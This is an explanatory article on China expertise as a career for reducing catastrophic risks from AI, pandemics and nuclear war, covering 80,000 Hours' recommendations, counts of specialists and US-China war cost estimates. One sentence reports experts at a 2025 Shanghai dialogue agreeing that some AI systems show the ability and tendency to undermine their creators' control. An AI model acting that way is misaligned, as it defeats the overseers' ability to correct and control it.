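# China expertise as a career path for reducing global catastrophic risks

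## What China expertise means and how it came to be recommended

China expertise is a working knowledge of Chinese sources, institutions and networks, good enough that other people rely on one's judgement about the country. Diplomats, journalists, investors and scholars have long made careers of it. A smaller group develops it to help reduce global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). The most severe are called existential risks because they could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

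A China specialist is someone whose main professional value is China expertise. Other people combine that expertise with a second field, such as machine learning, biosecurity, law or arms control. Much of the published advice on the career comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity named after the approximate number of hours in a working life.

### What the expertise consists of

People use the term "China expertise" loosely. In Germany, the federal education ministry has paid universities to build up "China competence". Zeitgeschichte-online's *China competence and China expertise* points out that speakers there often use the two terms interchangeably without making clear what they mean by either. The ministry's 2016 guidelines define China competence as a combination of language skills, specialised knowledge and intercultural skills.

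Andrea Frenzel and Nadine Godehardt, of the German foreign-policy institute SWP, start from the same elements in SWP's *Improving Europe's China Competence* (2020), but they also expect a competent person to apply the knowledge to new situations and to see how a particular problem fits into overall China policy. They warn that business experience usually doesn't transfer beyond the sector where someone acquired it. Ten years of buying components in Shenzhen, for example, teach a person little about how a ministry in Beijing drafts a rule on AI. They use "intercultural skill" to mean the ability to reconstruct how a matter looks from within the other political system, rather than etiquette. This requires knowing the party-state, the arrangement in which Communist Party bodies direct state bodies at every level. Frenzel and Godehardt think such knowledge protects people against both propaganda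 and the caricature of innocent ordinary Chinese people and cunning party officials.

People disagree about how much of this can be learned from abroad. The political scientist David M. Lampton chaired a working group on the question for the US-China Education Trust (USCET), and in USCET's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) he calls for people who understand China both from the "outside-in" and from the "inside-out". The group values study in Taiwan and other Chinese-speaking societies but holds that it cannot replace first-hand experience of the mainland, which fewer Americans now get. Censorship also makes China harder to study from a distance, because it affects the media and official data that analysts abroad depend on.

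Work on catastrophic risks also requires knowledge of a specific risk. A fluent Chinese speaker who knows nothing about pathogens cannot advise anyone on biosecurity, so 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand how China relates to one particular global problem. A specialist should know enough that Western organisations would want to ask for advice.

### Why China matters to these risks

China is a major player in AI. It has its own frontier models, and its government's spending on AI research is of the same order of magnitude as the American government's, according to an estimate cited in 80,000 Hours' *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*. If only one of the two countries adopted safety measures, they would not cover a large share of the world's advanced AI.

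Nearly a fifth of humanity lives in China, so no plan for containing a pandemic works without including China. Before COVID-19, 80,000 Hours had already traced several outbreaks to the region, including the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 and the SARS outbreak of 2003. For engineered pandemics, the state of Chinese synthetic biology and Chinese biologists' attitudes to safety matter more, and the charity wants more people to have expertise in both.

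China affects the risk of nuclear war because it has nuclear weapons and is North Korea's largest trading partner. Its dispute with the United States over Taiwan could also turn into a war between nuclear powers. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, wrote about that danger with Pradyumna Prasad after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. They wrote that China's leaders are committed to taking the island and that the United States treats preventing this as a security priority.

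### What specialists do

Western governments are the most obvious users of China expertise. Specialists work for them directly or at think tanks, where they follow Chinese developments, write reports and brief officials. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, a review of careers that combine the two subjects, notes that journalists often quote think-tank researchers, so their work also reaches the public. Researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI have testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress. Another think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has received money to study how people in China see the biosecurity risks of new biotechnology.

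Other specialists take part in unofficial talks, often called "track two" dialogues, between experts from different countries who do not formally represent their governments. Someone has to know whom to invite and judge how each side will react to a proposal before anyone makes it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, hosts the Beijing Seminar on International Security, which 80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* cites as an example. The non-profit also ran a simulation of nuclear smuggling with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, to find out where the two countries could cooperate. In 2025, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts joined a dialogue on AI in Shanghai, where participants agreed that some current systems already show both the ability and the tendency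 to undermine their creators' control.

Translation is a more modest use of China expertise, and too little is translated from Chinese into English. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has observed that Chinese readers quickly get translations of what Western outlets report about AI, while English-speaking readers get far less of what Chinese outlets report. His newsletter, CSET's translations and Stanford University's DigiChina project try to fill that gap. Native Mandarin speakers have also advised on the Chinese editions of *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*, two books about AI risk. Such work requires knowing what a phrase suggests to Chinese readers as well as its literal meaning. The first Chinese rendering of "effective altruism", the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, suggested a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, and 80,000 Hours found that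 one candidate for "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game.

Safety research inside China is a separate career path, which includes technical AI work at companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and at university groups such as Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab. Others research AI governance at Chinese think tanks, most of which have some tie to the government and so have more direct access to policymakers than Western think tanks do. 80,000 Hours warns that a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might reduce the risks, or might merely speed up the technology and intensify the race. In biosecurity, Tianjin University has had a centre for biosafety strategy since 2016. Researchers who grew up in China already know the language and much of how its institutions work, but they still need years to learn the technical field.

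Finally, organisations that work to reduce catastrophic risks want advice on China for their own work. A specialist at a research group might study the political and economic forces that shape how China deploys AI, or work out how Chinese and foreign companies could avoid racing each other. One at a Western AI company might warn colleagues about how Chinese readers will take an announcement, or start a joint safety project with a Chinese laboratory.

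Few of these jobs call for China expertise alone. The analyst also has to know how policy gets made, and the safety researcher has to know machine learning. In its guide to China expertise, 80,000 Hours says that people will usually need a complementary skill, such as research, communication or organisation-building, for their knowledge of China to be useful.

### The recommendation of 2018

80,000 Hours is a charity that helped to start effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. The charity's staff decide which global problems are most pressing, work out what kinds of people are in short supply to work on them, and steer graduates towards those roles. The charity calls the roles it most wants to see filled "priority paths".

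80,000 Hours (2018) dates the first version of its China guide to 28 February 2018. In that guide, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, and Brian Tse proposed that some effective altruists specialise in China. Few effective altruists knew much about the country, whose government had announced a plan the previous summer to lead the world in AI. The proposal added "China specialists" to the charity's priority paths. The charity published the full list on 12 August in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (80,000 Hours, 2018). China specialists came eighth of ten, after biorisk research and before earning money in quantitative trading to give away, according to the order in 80,000 Hours' *These are the world's highest impact career paths*.

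In the guide, Todd and Tse said they wanted at least 10 people in the effective altruism community to have good knowledge of the area within a few years. They defined good knowledge as at least three years spent studying the relevant topics, living in China, or both. They suggested that four of the 10 focus on AI, two on biological risk, two on foreign relations and one on something else, although these figures add up to nine. Since some people would drop out or turn to other things, they thought it reasonable for 30 or more to try the path seriously, and for the community to build a network of over 100 within two years.

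These figures are Todd and Tse's rough guess at what one movement wanted for its own purposes, and they leave out the many China experts in universities, ministries and companies who had no connection with it. The guide's career advice rested on several weeks' research that 80,000 Hours commissioned from an expert who had studied and worked in Beijing and Hong Kong, and the charity calls that work "very preliminary". Todd and Tse had in mind a researcher or adviser with strong ties to effective altruism and a few good contacts among Chinese experts. They advised against going to China to campaign for the movement.

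It is hard to tell whether the community reached its targets. 80,000 Hours reports in its later review of AI careers that more people have explored the area since 2018. But 80,000 Hours also says in its guide to the skill that only a few people known to its staff have really tried to acquire it, so the organization is "not quite sure what success looks like".

### A narrower focus and two ratings

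Four years after the guide, on 9 February 2022, 80,000 Hours (2022) published a separate review limited to AI safety and governance. Its main argument left out nuclear weapons, pandemics and factory farming, which Todd and Tse had covered. The charity explained the addition in a thread, available as an undated repost titled *Which career paths are highest-impact?*. Its staff wrote that China had little AI safety research at the time, but that there was a good chance the most powerful AI systems would come from China within the next 50 years. They also said in the thread that the charity had moved the broader "China specialists" path down to "sometimes recommended", but gave no reason for the move.

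80,000 Hours revised the AI review in February 2026, according to its archive. The earlier version, *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, sorted jobs by whether they suited Chinese citizens, and drew part of its evidence of Chinese interest in safety from a 2020 survey of 49 AI researchers. The new version sorts jobs by type of work and replaces the survey with more recent events, including China's 2023 rules on generative AI and a 2025 governance framework that acknowledges humans could lose control of AI. The revision did not change the rating.

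That rating differs oddly from the older guide's. The broad 2018 guide is now rated "Recommended", with a note that this rests on a medium-depth investigation. The AI review is rated "Sometimes recommended — personal fit dependent", after a shallow investigation. The charity says a recommended career may be the best choice for someone well suited to it, while a sometimes recommended one will be best for some people if their fit is especially good. Personal fit here means how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work compared with their other options.

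The broad path therefore has the higher label, but 80,000 Hours' *The highest-impact career paths our research has identified so far* puts the AI path higher. It ranks the AI path sixth among eleven top careers, in rough order of expected impact, and lists the broad path further down in an unranked group of other options. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain the difference in labels in either its 2018 guide to the broad path or its review of the AI path. Neither order should count for much when choosing one's own career, especially since both labels depend on fit.

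Someone considering this career can specialise in China, learn another field first and bring in China later, or do other work altogether. Advice from 80,000 Hours supports each option for some people. Todd and Tse made the case for specialising. In its guide to the skill, 80,000 Hours says that for many people the best first step may have "absolutely nothing to do with an emerging power". The 2018 guide says that people with strong quantitative skills should probably go straight into technical AI research, biorisk or something similar, with or without a China focus. Part of the disagreement is about facts. It concerns whether experts or jobs for them are in short supply, whether governments and companies decide differently about catastrophic risks when they understand China better, and whether a newcomer can learn enough in time, given AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach given levels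 of ability). It also concerns whether living in China keeps people from holding a security clearance, the permission to see classified information that many government posts require. The rest depends on what a person already knows, which passport they hold, and how good they would be at something else.

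## The case for making China the main speciality

Effective altruists usually judge a cause by how much is at stake, how few people work on it and how much extra work would help. They call these scale, neglectedness and tractability. Schneider and Prasad used almost the same headings in their 2022 proposal for more research on China, and 80,000 Hours reasons in a similar way about careers in AI. Put together, the case has five steps:

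1. China has a large influence on the risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war.
2. Reducing those risks takes coordination between China and other countries, or at least an accurate understanding of one another.
3. Very few people work on this.
4. One more capable person therefore makes a large difference.
5. Knowledge of China stays useful if plans change.

All five are claims about facts. Hardly anyone disputes that China matters to these risks, and Schneider puts the probability at 100%. 80,000 Hours thinks the skill will keep its value because Western demand for people who know China is growing. People disagree more about the steps in between, such as whether coordination is achievable, who counts as working on it, and whether being one of a few people means having much effect.

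### Why coordination might need specialists

The argument for coordination comes from economics. When one country makes its AI safer, the whole world benefits, but that country alone bears the burdens, such as slower progress. Even a large country gets only a small share of the benefit, so it will tend to do less than would be best for everyone. 80,000 Hours points out that governments overcame the same difficulty when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. It expects AI to be harder, because governments and companies see large gains in being first and may take less care over safety as a result.

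The charity qualifies this in its notes, pointing out that drug companies also gain by being first, but regulation, legal liability and market pressure keep them from abandoning safety. An AI company might even prefer to come second and learn from the leader's research. Whether a race would sacrifice safety therefore depends on rules and incentives.

Advocates also doubt that the United States and China will start cooperating without help. According to power transition theory, conflict becomes more likely when a rising country catches up with the dominant one and dislikes the existing order. Scholars disagree about whether the theory is sound and whether it applies to these two countries. The two governments also differ over values and the legitimate uses of technology, which makes it harder for officials on each side to understand how the other sees a proposal.

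A more modest version of the argument doesn't require the two governments to agree on anything. Schneider argues that wars have come about because leaders misread their adversaries. He thinks that if American officials had understood the split between Japan's army and navy, they might have designed sanctions that did not lead to the attack on Pearl Harbor. He makes similar claims about Hitler in the 1930s and about Vietnam. He chose these three cases with hindsight, and they don't show how often leaders received good analysis and ignored it. But if Schneider is right, a specialist in Washington or London can be useful even when the Chinese government refuses to talk.

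Recent events give some support to the hope for coordination. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a contest essay, cooperation on policy broke down under the second Trump administration while cooperation on research grew. One product of the research cooperation was a shared glossary of AI terms, from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University. In September 2026, the two governments decided to seek talks on AI, as Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported. By November, the announcement for Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) said both countries were moving forward with a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents.

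This news makes coordination look more achievable, but if diplomats can arrange it on their own, extra specialists matter less. The value of becoming a specialist therefore depends on what is holding the talks back. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the obstacle is partly mistrust and partly that neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test AI models with authority over national security and access to the top leadership.

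Knowledge of the bureaucracy helps with that kind of problem. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* sets out which Chinese bodies handle which parts of AI policy. The Ministry of Science and Technology played a major role in the early AI plans, but since a reorganisation in 2023 it has served as the office of a new Party commission and concentrated on strategy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology does much of the technical work behind AI regulations, and the National Development and Reform Commission leads the plan to spread AI through the economy. An American delegation that relied on an account from 2017 could easily ask to meet the wrong ministry.

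### How many people already do this work

The best-known figure for AI is a guess by 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on coordination between China and the West as of 2021. 80,000 Hours started from another guess, that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance. In October 2021, its staff counted three people out of 60 (5%) working on China-related topics at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI. They allowed for up to 10% across the whole field, which gives a ceiling of 100.

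Three people at two Western organisations are a thin basis for a worldwide estimate. The charity kept the figure when it revised the review in 2026, but the number today is probably higher. The revised review lists Chinese institutions that have taken up AI safety and governance since the original estimate, including the China AI Development and Safety Association, which dates from 2024.

In 2022, Schneider made a broader count of people outside the US government whose research on China feeds into policy. He estimated that the most influential Washington think tanks had about 15 senior fellows and two dozen research assistants with at least passable Mandarin. He added 50 people at federally funded research centres such as RAND, 100 at military universities and 250 academics. His figure for academics was a rough one, based on a programme that trains 20 China scholars every two years to make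 their work more useful to policymakers. These groups total about 440, and adding academics outside the US and China brought his estimate to around 700.

Schneider warned that some of his numbers could be wrong by a factor of two. He is also inconsistent about what the total covers, since his summary describes the 700 as people in the United States. His figures for particular subjects are much smaller:

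- about three people on Chinese biotechnology, none of whom studied it as a source of catastrophic risk
- about five on nuclear policy
- about 20 on the Chinese military as a whole
- about a dozen on how the Party's top leaders make decisions

For comparison, Schneider estimated that nearly 6,000 American economists contribute in some way to debate about the policy of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. This exaggerates the gap, because he defined the economists' field more broadly than China policy. In a footnote he concedes that an equally broad definition of China policy, including historians and international relations scholars, might double his count to 1,200.

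Newer research suggests the community is larger. For *China Watchers*, Keller, Dornschneider-Elkink and Tung (2025) asked experts on contemporary Chinese politics to name other experts, then asked those people to do the same. They began with 43 names in 2019 and had 2,200 by March 2024. About 30%, or roughly 660 people, worked in the United States, and 13% of the worldwide total worked at think tanks. They also cite the sociologist David McCourt, who puts the American community alone at "multiple thousands".

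The gap between 660 and several thousand comes largely from different definitions of an expert. Keller and colleagues counted only people whom their peers recognised as knowing Chinese politics, while McCourt's wider community includes people who influence China policy without a background in Chinese studies. In 2019 about 140 people signed an open letter urging Washington to take a hard line on China, and only nine of them appear in Keller's database. Some of the others were military officers, and one signed as a painter. A peer-nomination list probably also misses junior researchers whom few colleagues know yet.

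Schneider's claim that the flow of new researchers had not increased also looks doubtful. For *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (2021), Berris, Costigan and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 125 American institutions in December 2020 and received 82 replies. Of those, 39 said their staff had grown over the previous three to five years for reasons unrelated to COVID-19, and 11 said it had shrunk. Half reported larger budgets. One reviewer complained about a "proliferation of self-identified China experts" who were mostly interested in American policy and added little understanding of China.

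The same institutions still saw gaps that matter for catastrophic risks. They listed AI and Chinese science policy among the subjects needing more research, and they thought public health was too cut off from work on security. Neither Berris and colleagues nor Keller and colleagues counted specialists in biosecurity or nuclear policy separately, so their results cannot confirm or replace Schneider's figures of three and five. The case that China expertise is neglected is therefore much stronger for those narrow subjects than for China studies in general.

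The supply of people with deep experience of China may also be shrinking. USCET estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, compared with 11,000 in 2019, and most of them go on short undergraduate programmes. It expects a critical shortage within a decade as older specialists retire. Employers may still not create enough posts for the people who do train.

### What a war between the United States and China would cost

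Schneider and Prasad estimated how many years of life would be lost in a conventional (non-nuclear) war over Taiwan, in three scenarios. A short war would last less than a year and stay in Taiwan and East Asia. A limited war would last more than 18 months and include attacks on both the US and Chinese mainlands, until the two sides decided to stop. In a total war, both countries would mobilise their whole economies and fight for years.

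| Scenario | Deaths assumed in the US, China and Taiwan | Life-years lost (millions) | Probability if war breaks out | Contribution to the average (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short war | 10,000; 15,000; about 1% of the population | 103.7 | 65% | 67.4 |
| Limited war | 0.3%; 1%; 5% of the population | 1,169.5 | 25% | 292.4 |
| Total war | 1%; 3%; 10% of the population | 3,338.1 | 5% | 166.9 |
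| Weighted sum | | | 95% | 526.7 |

The largest entry shows how the calculation works. In a total war, 3% of China's 1.4 billion people would die, which is 42 million. Schneider and Prasad's result of 1,764 million life-years implies that each person killed would lose 42 years. They assume 1.5 injuries for every death and ten years of life lost per injury, which adds 630 million life-years for China. They do the same for the other two combatants, then add deaths from famine in low-income countries and a two-year loss for everyone the war pushes into extreme poverty.

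They multiply each scenario's total by its probability and add the results to get an average of about 527 million life-years. But their probabilities sum to only 95%. The table in their proposal gives the limited war a 25% chance, while the text gives it 30%. With 30%, the limited war contributes 350.9 million and the average rises to about 585 million.

The overall figures combine very different scenarios. In the short war, famine and poverty outside the fighting account for almost nine-tenths of the loss. In the weighted average, about three-fifths comes from Chinese deaths and injuries, nearly all of them in the two longer wars. Schneider and Prasad have little evidence about those longer wars because no major powers have fought on that scale since 1945, and they call their estimates of American deaths "very shaky conjecture". They write in their summary that the combatants could lose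 over 2 billion life-years in a conventional war, but losses reach that level only in the total war, which they give a 5% chance.

All of these figures assume that a war has started, so they must be multiplied by the chance of war to give the expected loss. The proposal first made a serious mistake about that chance, citing the forecasting website Metaculus for even odds of a US–China war by 2050. Stephen Clare, who has written about the likelihood of a third world war, pointed out in a comment that the forecast covered war between any two of the world's ten biggest military spenders. He put the chance of a serious US–China war by 2050 at 10–20%, and Schneider changed the summary to "perhaps a 15% chance". At 15%, the expected loss is about 79 million life-years. Clare's range gives 53 to 105 million.

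Those odds date from 2022. In December 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS polled 79 former officials and China experts for *Surveying the Experts*, and none believed that China saw the United States as a close partner. CSIS asked how they expected relations to develop in 2026, which is too short a period to update the probability of war by 2050. Anyone with a newer forecast can adjust the result, which rises or falls with the chance of war by about 26 million expected life-years per five percentage points.

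Clare also thought the model left out the most important consequences. Fear of war could push both countries to deploy military AI or develop biological weapons, and a war could wreck the institutions that might otherwise prevent pandemics. The model also leaves out nuclear weapons, which lowers its estimate further. So the true expected harm could well be higher than the model's estimate, although nobody can say by how much.

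In the model, lowering the chance of war by one percentage point would save about 5 million life-years on average, which explains why advocates care about small changes in risk. But the model doesn't estimate how much research or how many careers that reduction would take.

### From research to lower risk

Schneider addressed that problem by listing his own odds for each link between research and lower risk:

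- China matters significantly for catastrophic risk: 100%.
- Western philanthropic money for research can influence policy towards China around the world: 80–90%.
- More money can improve research on China and on how to deal with it: 75–90%.
- The way the world deals with China could materially reduce the risks: 40–60%.
- Western-funded research can directly influence Chinese policy enough to reduce the risks: 20–40%.

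Schneider calls these figures hunches and doesn't multiply them. The estimate for influencing Beijing directly shouldn't be multiplied with the rest, because that is an alternative route. If each of the others assumes that the ones above it hold, multiplying them gives a 24% to 49% chance that better research can reduce the risks by improving other countries' policies, though the reduction could be tiny.

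Schneider gives his lowest odds to influencing Chinese policy directly, but he calls the effect of one additional researcher on the chance of a great-power war the "most challenging" link in the case. For that researcher to have an effect, they have to understand something new about China, governments have to change their policy because of it, and the new policy has to make war less likely. A long-serving CIA analyst of China who read the proposal gave much lower odds than Schneider that philanthropic funding could change either country's policy enough to matter. The analyst doubted that misunderstanding was a major cause of the danger, but still favoured more public research on China because it costs so little.

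Schneider was also writing for donors, so his odds concern what money can do for a whole field. Applying them to one person's career requires a further assumption. His most encouraging example is Saif Khan, a former lawyer with a physics degree who joined CSET and within two years knew more than anyone else about American semiconductor policy. This fits the idea that newcomers can quickly become valuable where few others work. But Schneider gives much of the credit to CSET, which had $55 million over five years from the foundation Open Philanthropy and could let its researchers concentrate on one subject. A talented person without such backing might achieve far less.

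80,000 Hours is candid about the likely outcome. For a career in China-related AI work to have an unusually large effect, four things have to go right:

- The person has to be in a position to influence important decisions when they come up.
- They have to know enough, and judge well enough, to improve those decisions.
- AI has to turn out to be as consequential as the charity fears.
- Coordination has to be possible without being so easy that it would happen anyway.

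The charity thinks it is unlikely that all four will hold, so it expects the median person on this path to have little impact. It recommends the work because the effect could be very large if they do. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good therefore has less reason to choose it.

### Why China rather than India or Russia

Much of this reasoning could apply to other large countries. In *Great Power Coordination*, a guide to research topics for students, McMahon-Cole (2022) names India and Russia alongside China and the United States as countries whose cooperation matters most. McMahon-Cole still considers research on the US–China relationship especially vital because of the two countries' economic, technological and military power.

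In their 2018 guide from 80,000 Hours, Todd and Tse explain why they did not also prioritise Russia or India specialists. They thought Russia was much less likely than China to play a central role in AI or biotechnology because its technology industry is weaker. Russia also has a smaller population and a smaller economy that had grown far more slowly. They considered India less likely than China to lead in new technologies too. And because many Indians speak English, more people can already explain the country to outsiders, which reduces the need for more specialists.

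Americans have also studied China less than its importance would suggest. Todd and Tse cite figures from 2013, when about 61,000 students at American colleges were learning Chinese, compared with 67,000 learning Japanese and 198,000 learning French. By Schneider's count, English readers could choose from well over a dozen serious biographies of Vladimir Putin, while the first biography of Xi Jinping came out only in April 2022, almost ten years after Xi took power.

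The preference for China is strongest in AI and biotechnology. It is weaker for nuclear war, because Russia has far more warheads than China and because Todd and Tse's comparison rests mainly on technology and economic weight. But Schneider considers a clash between China and India one of the more plausible ways a nuclear war could start this century, and understanding that danger requires knowledge of both countries. He also says that India, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom have even fewer China analysts than the United States.

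Todd and Tse thought too few people had explored careers focused on Russia or India, and expected such a career to be a very high-impact choice for some. A person who already speaks Russian or Hindi and has contacts in the country would give up a considerable head start by switching to China.

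## The case for learning another field first, or choosing other work

A head start in a subject can be worth as much as a head start in a language. Someone halfway through a biology doctorate gives up a lot by turning to China full-time, even if China is the right country to study. They could finish the doctorate and study China later, or leave China work to others if they would do more good doing something else.

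### Learning another field first

Schneider built his own career on China, but he warns newcomers that "China generalists are a dying breed". He suggests pairing China expertise with another skill, such as data science or energy policy. The pairing helps an applicant stand out and shows employers that the applicant can master a subject other than China, even when the job is unrelated to the pairing.

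80,000 Hours suggests that people interested in future technology may do better to study synthetic biology or machine learning first and turn towards China later. It also advises students to choose the highest-ranked university they can, in China or elsewhere, because there are many other ways to spend time in the country.

Learning another field first protects people if their plans change. A machine-learning graduate who loses interest in China, or cannot get a visa, still has a profession. They have also put off the years in China that might prevent them from getting a security clearance. If no suitable China job is available, 80,000 Hours also suggests considering a great policy job on another subject, since people can switch back later. Practitioners on a careers panel gave similar advice, according to USCET's *Event Recap*. One valued knowing how American policy decisions get made as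 well as knowing the subject, and another advised people to stay close to the China field even if their day job is in another area.

People who grew up in China have even more reason to focus on a second field, because they already speak Chinese. Chinese think tanks and university departments that work on AI governance typically prefer undergraduate degrees in computer science, AI or electronic engineering to degrees in the humanities, according to 80,000 Hours. Also having a postgraduate degree in public policy makes a candidate stronger. DeepSeek has advertised compliance jobs, titled "AGI Legal Counsel", that call for legal expertise and some technical fluency.

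### How Khan and Zwetsloot became authorities

Schneider's two examples of newcomers who quickly became authorities both worked at CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Saif Khan, who made his name on semiconductor policy, had been an intellectual property lawyer for a decade. According to his CSET staff profile, *Saif Khan*, he worked for a law firm and for technology companies including Hewlett-Packard, and has two degrees in physics. He could therefore already follow both regulations and technical accounts of how chips work. He later argued, in remarks that CSET reproduces, that policymakers need a deep understanding of both export control rules and the technology for the controls to achieve their aim without needless damage.

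Khan went on to work on technology at the National Security Council, advise the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and serve as the Secretary of Commerce's main adviser on AI policy. He is now at the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank. His IFP page, *Saif Khan*, lists two reports from late 2025 on whether the United States should sell advanced AI chips to China.

Remco Zwetsloot became known for his work on the immigration of skilled workers, but he started in a much more distant field. In the Brookings podcast interview *America's human capital edge* (2023), he recalls spending two summers in Bosnia learning the language for his doctorate at Yale, in which he planned to study how villages reconcile after a war. He became more interested in AI after AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world champion at the board game Go. He took leave from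 Yale and in 2018 joined OpenAI, whose policy team had about two people.

When CSET opened, its staff asked people in Congress, the White House, the Defense Department and industry which important AI issues were getting too little attention. Many mentioned the supply of skilled workers, and there were few good studies of it. Zwetsloot decided to study it, although his only background in the subject was his experience as an immigrant from the Netherlands. He found that more than half of the people working in the United States with graduate degrees in computer science were foreign-born. He and his colleagues also projected that by 2025 China would produce nearly 80,000 doctorates a year in science and engineering, about twice as many as the United States. Jude Blanchette, a China specialist who co-hosted the podcast, said Zwetsloot's work had inspired much of a year-long project on competition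 for talent.

These careers show that a capable outsider can become a leading expert on a narrow subject within a couple of years. They are weaker evidence for learning a second field in advance. Khan already knew much of his second field when he started, but Zwetsloot learned his on the job. Neither man took a degree in Chinese studies. Much of the China expertise came from their organisation, which by Schneider's account had translated over 100 Chinese policy documents and had a data team of nine to support more than 30 analysts. A researcher at a small think tank might have to supply both the China expertise and the knowledge of the other field alone.

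Schneider also chose successful people as his examples. He thinks neither man was uniquely talented and says CSET helped about a dozen others in the same way, but he doesn't say how many similar people tried and failed elsewhere. Zwetsloot describes his life as "a succession of lucky strokes".

### Chips, biosecurity and nuclear arms control

Semiconductors are the clearest example of how knowledge of China and of another field can be worth more together. Advanced AI runs on advanced chips, which the United States has tried to keep China from making. Chipmakers name each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. American export controls aimed to stop China at roughly the 14-nanometre generation, but in September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker.

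CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains how SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without the newest machines, which print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC couldn't get those, so it used older machines and split each complex pattern into several simpler ones, printed one after another. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had made its early 7-nanometre chips the same way. An engineer who knew that history had reason to doubt that the controls would work. Someone who knew only China's industrial plans would have understood that Beijing wanted such chips, but not that older machines could make them.

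Technical and commercial knowledge also helps people foresee side effects. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines, which gives the United States and its allies great leverage. But CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* points out that American equipment makers also manufacture abroad. Applied Materials, one of the largest, says it does half of its manufacturing in Singapore. An ordinary American export rule usually won't stop it from shipping those products to China. A rule that reaches overseas factories can, but over time it gives companies a reason to design American technology out of their products.

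Knowledge of China helps with different questions, such as which official goals will attract money and whether a reported breakthrough is real. Khan and two colleagues found in CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Beijing had made home-grown equipment a priority but that Chinese firms had serious weaknesses. Two other analysts later told Bloomberg that Chinese firms had gained ground in some tools but remained far behind in the machines that print circuits (CSET, *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*). In Germany, the technology think tank SNV and the China institute MERICS worked together on *China's semiconductor ecosystem* (2021), which includes one glossary for technical terms and another for Chinese terms and acronyms.

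*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) is a newer example, from AI research. It uses job adverts to infer the strategies of Chinese AI companies. A company has to describe the skills it wants, which reveals something about its plans and difficulties. A reader needs Chinese to understand the adverts and knowledge of machine learning to see what the requirements imply.

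In biosecurity, biologists can judge which research could make a pathogen more dangerous and which precautions would work. Suppose a Chinese ministry required companies that make DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. A biologist could say whether the screening would catch a sequence split across several orders, while a China specialist could say whether the rule was binding, who would enforce it and which scientists had shaped it. The vocabulary can also mislead outsiders, because the Chinese phrase *shengwu anquan* covers both preventing laboratory accidents and preventing deliberate misuse.

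80,000 Hours says in its 2018 guide that it knows of no organisation devoted to China's role in existential risks from engineered pandemics. It suggests working at a Western biosecurity organisation and applying knowledge of China there. The likely employer will therefore be hiring for biosecurity expertise, which is a practical reason to learn that first. The guide also mentions Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the first Chinese non-governmental organisation to take part in meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention. A foreign biologist would need some knowledge of China to judge how independent such a centre is.

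Nuclear arms control requires knowing what each side could check. Each side can use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but not the warheads on each missile, so a limit on warheads needs some other form of inspection. A China specialist can say how Beijing would see a demand for openness from a country with a much larger arsenal, and whose agreement would count. Chinese diplomats can discuss limits on missiles, but the missile forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission.

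Few people acquire this combination on purpose. Peter Mattis, a former intelligence professional whom Schneider quotes, wrote in 2015 that specialists on China's military mostly learn on the job, from whatever tasks and contracts they happen to get. Schneider names no one comparable to Khan in nuclear policy or biosecurity, so for those two fields the argument rests on the nature of the work and not on examples of actual careers.

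### Why specialists object to leaving China until later

Most of the specialists Schneider quotes worry about people who know too little about China, whatever else they know. One former CIA analyst told him that the worst problem in American intelligence on China was the number of non-experts working on it. Demand for analysis had grown faster than the agencies could hire and train people. Mattis also complained that narrow training produced niche experts instead of people who could "pull it all together".

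Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist then at the University of Michigan, told Congress in 2022 that collecting and translating Chinese documents was tedious, but that the hardest part was having the background to interpret them, which takes more than a few years to acquire. Her example was "common prosperity", Xi Jinping's campaign against inequality. She argued that Xi hadn't worked out how to restrain the excesses of capitalism without discouraging entrepreneurs, and had urged officials to experiment. A foreign reader might take the slogan for a finished plan, and a chip engineer who reads an industrial plan in translation could easily make the same mistake.

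Employers may not accept shallow knowledge of China either. The research firm China Policy advertised *analyst positions* with a December 2025 deadline, asking for expertise in Chinese economic or science policy and near-native Chinese. One advert is weak evidence about the whole market, but a candidate who fits this one would have studied both the policy area and the language for years.

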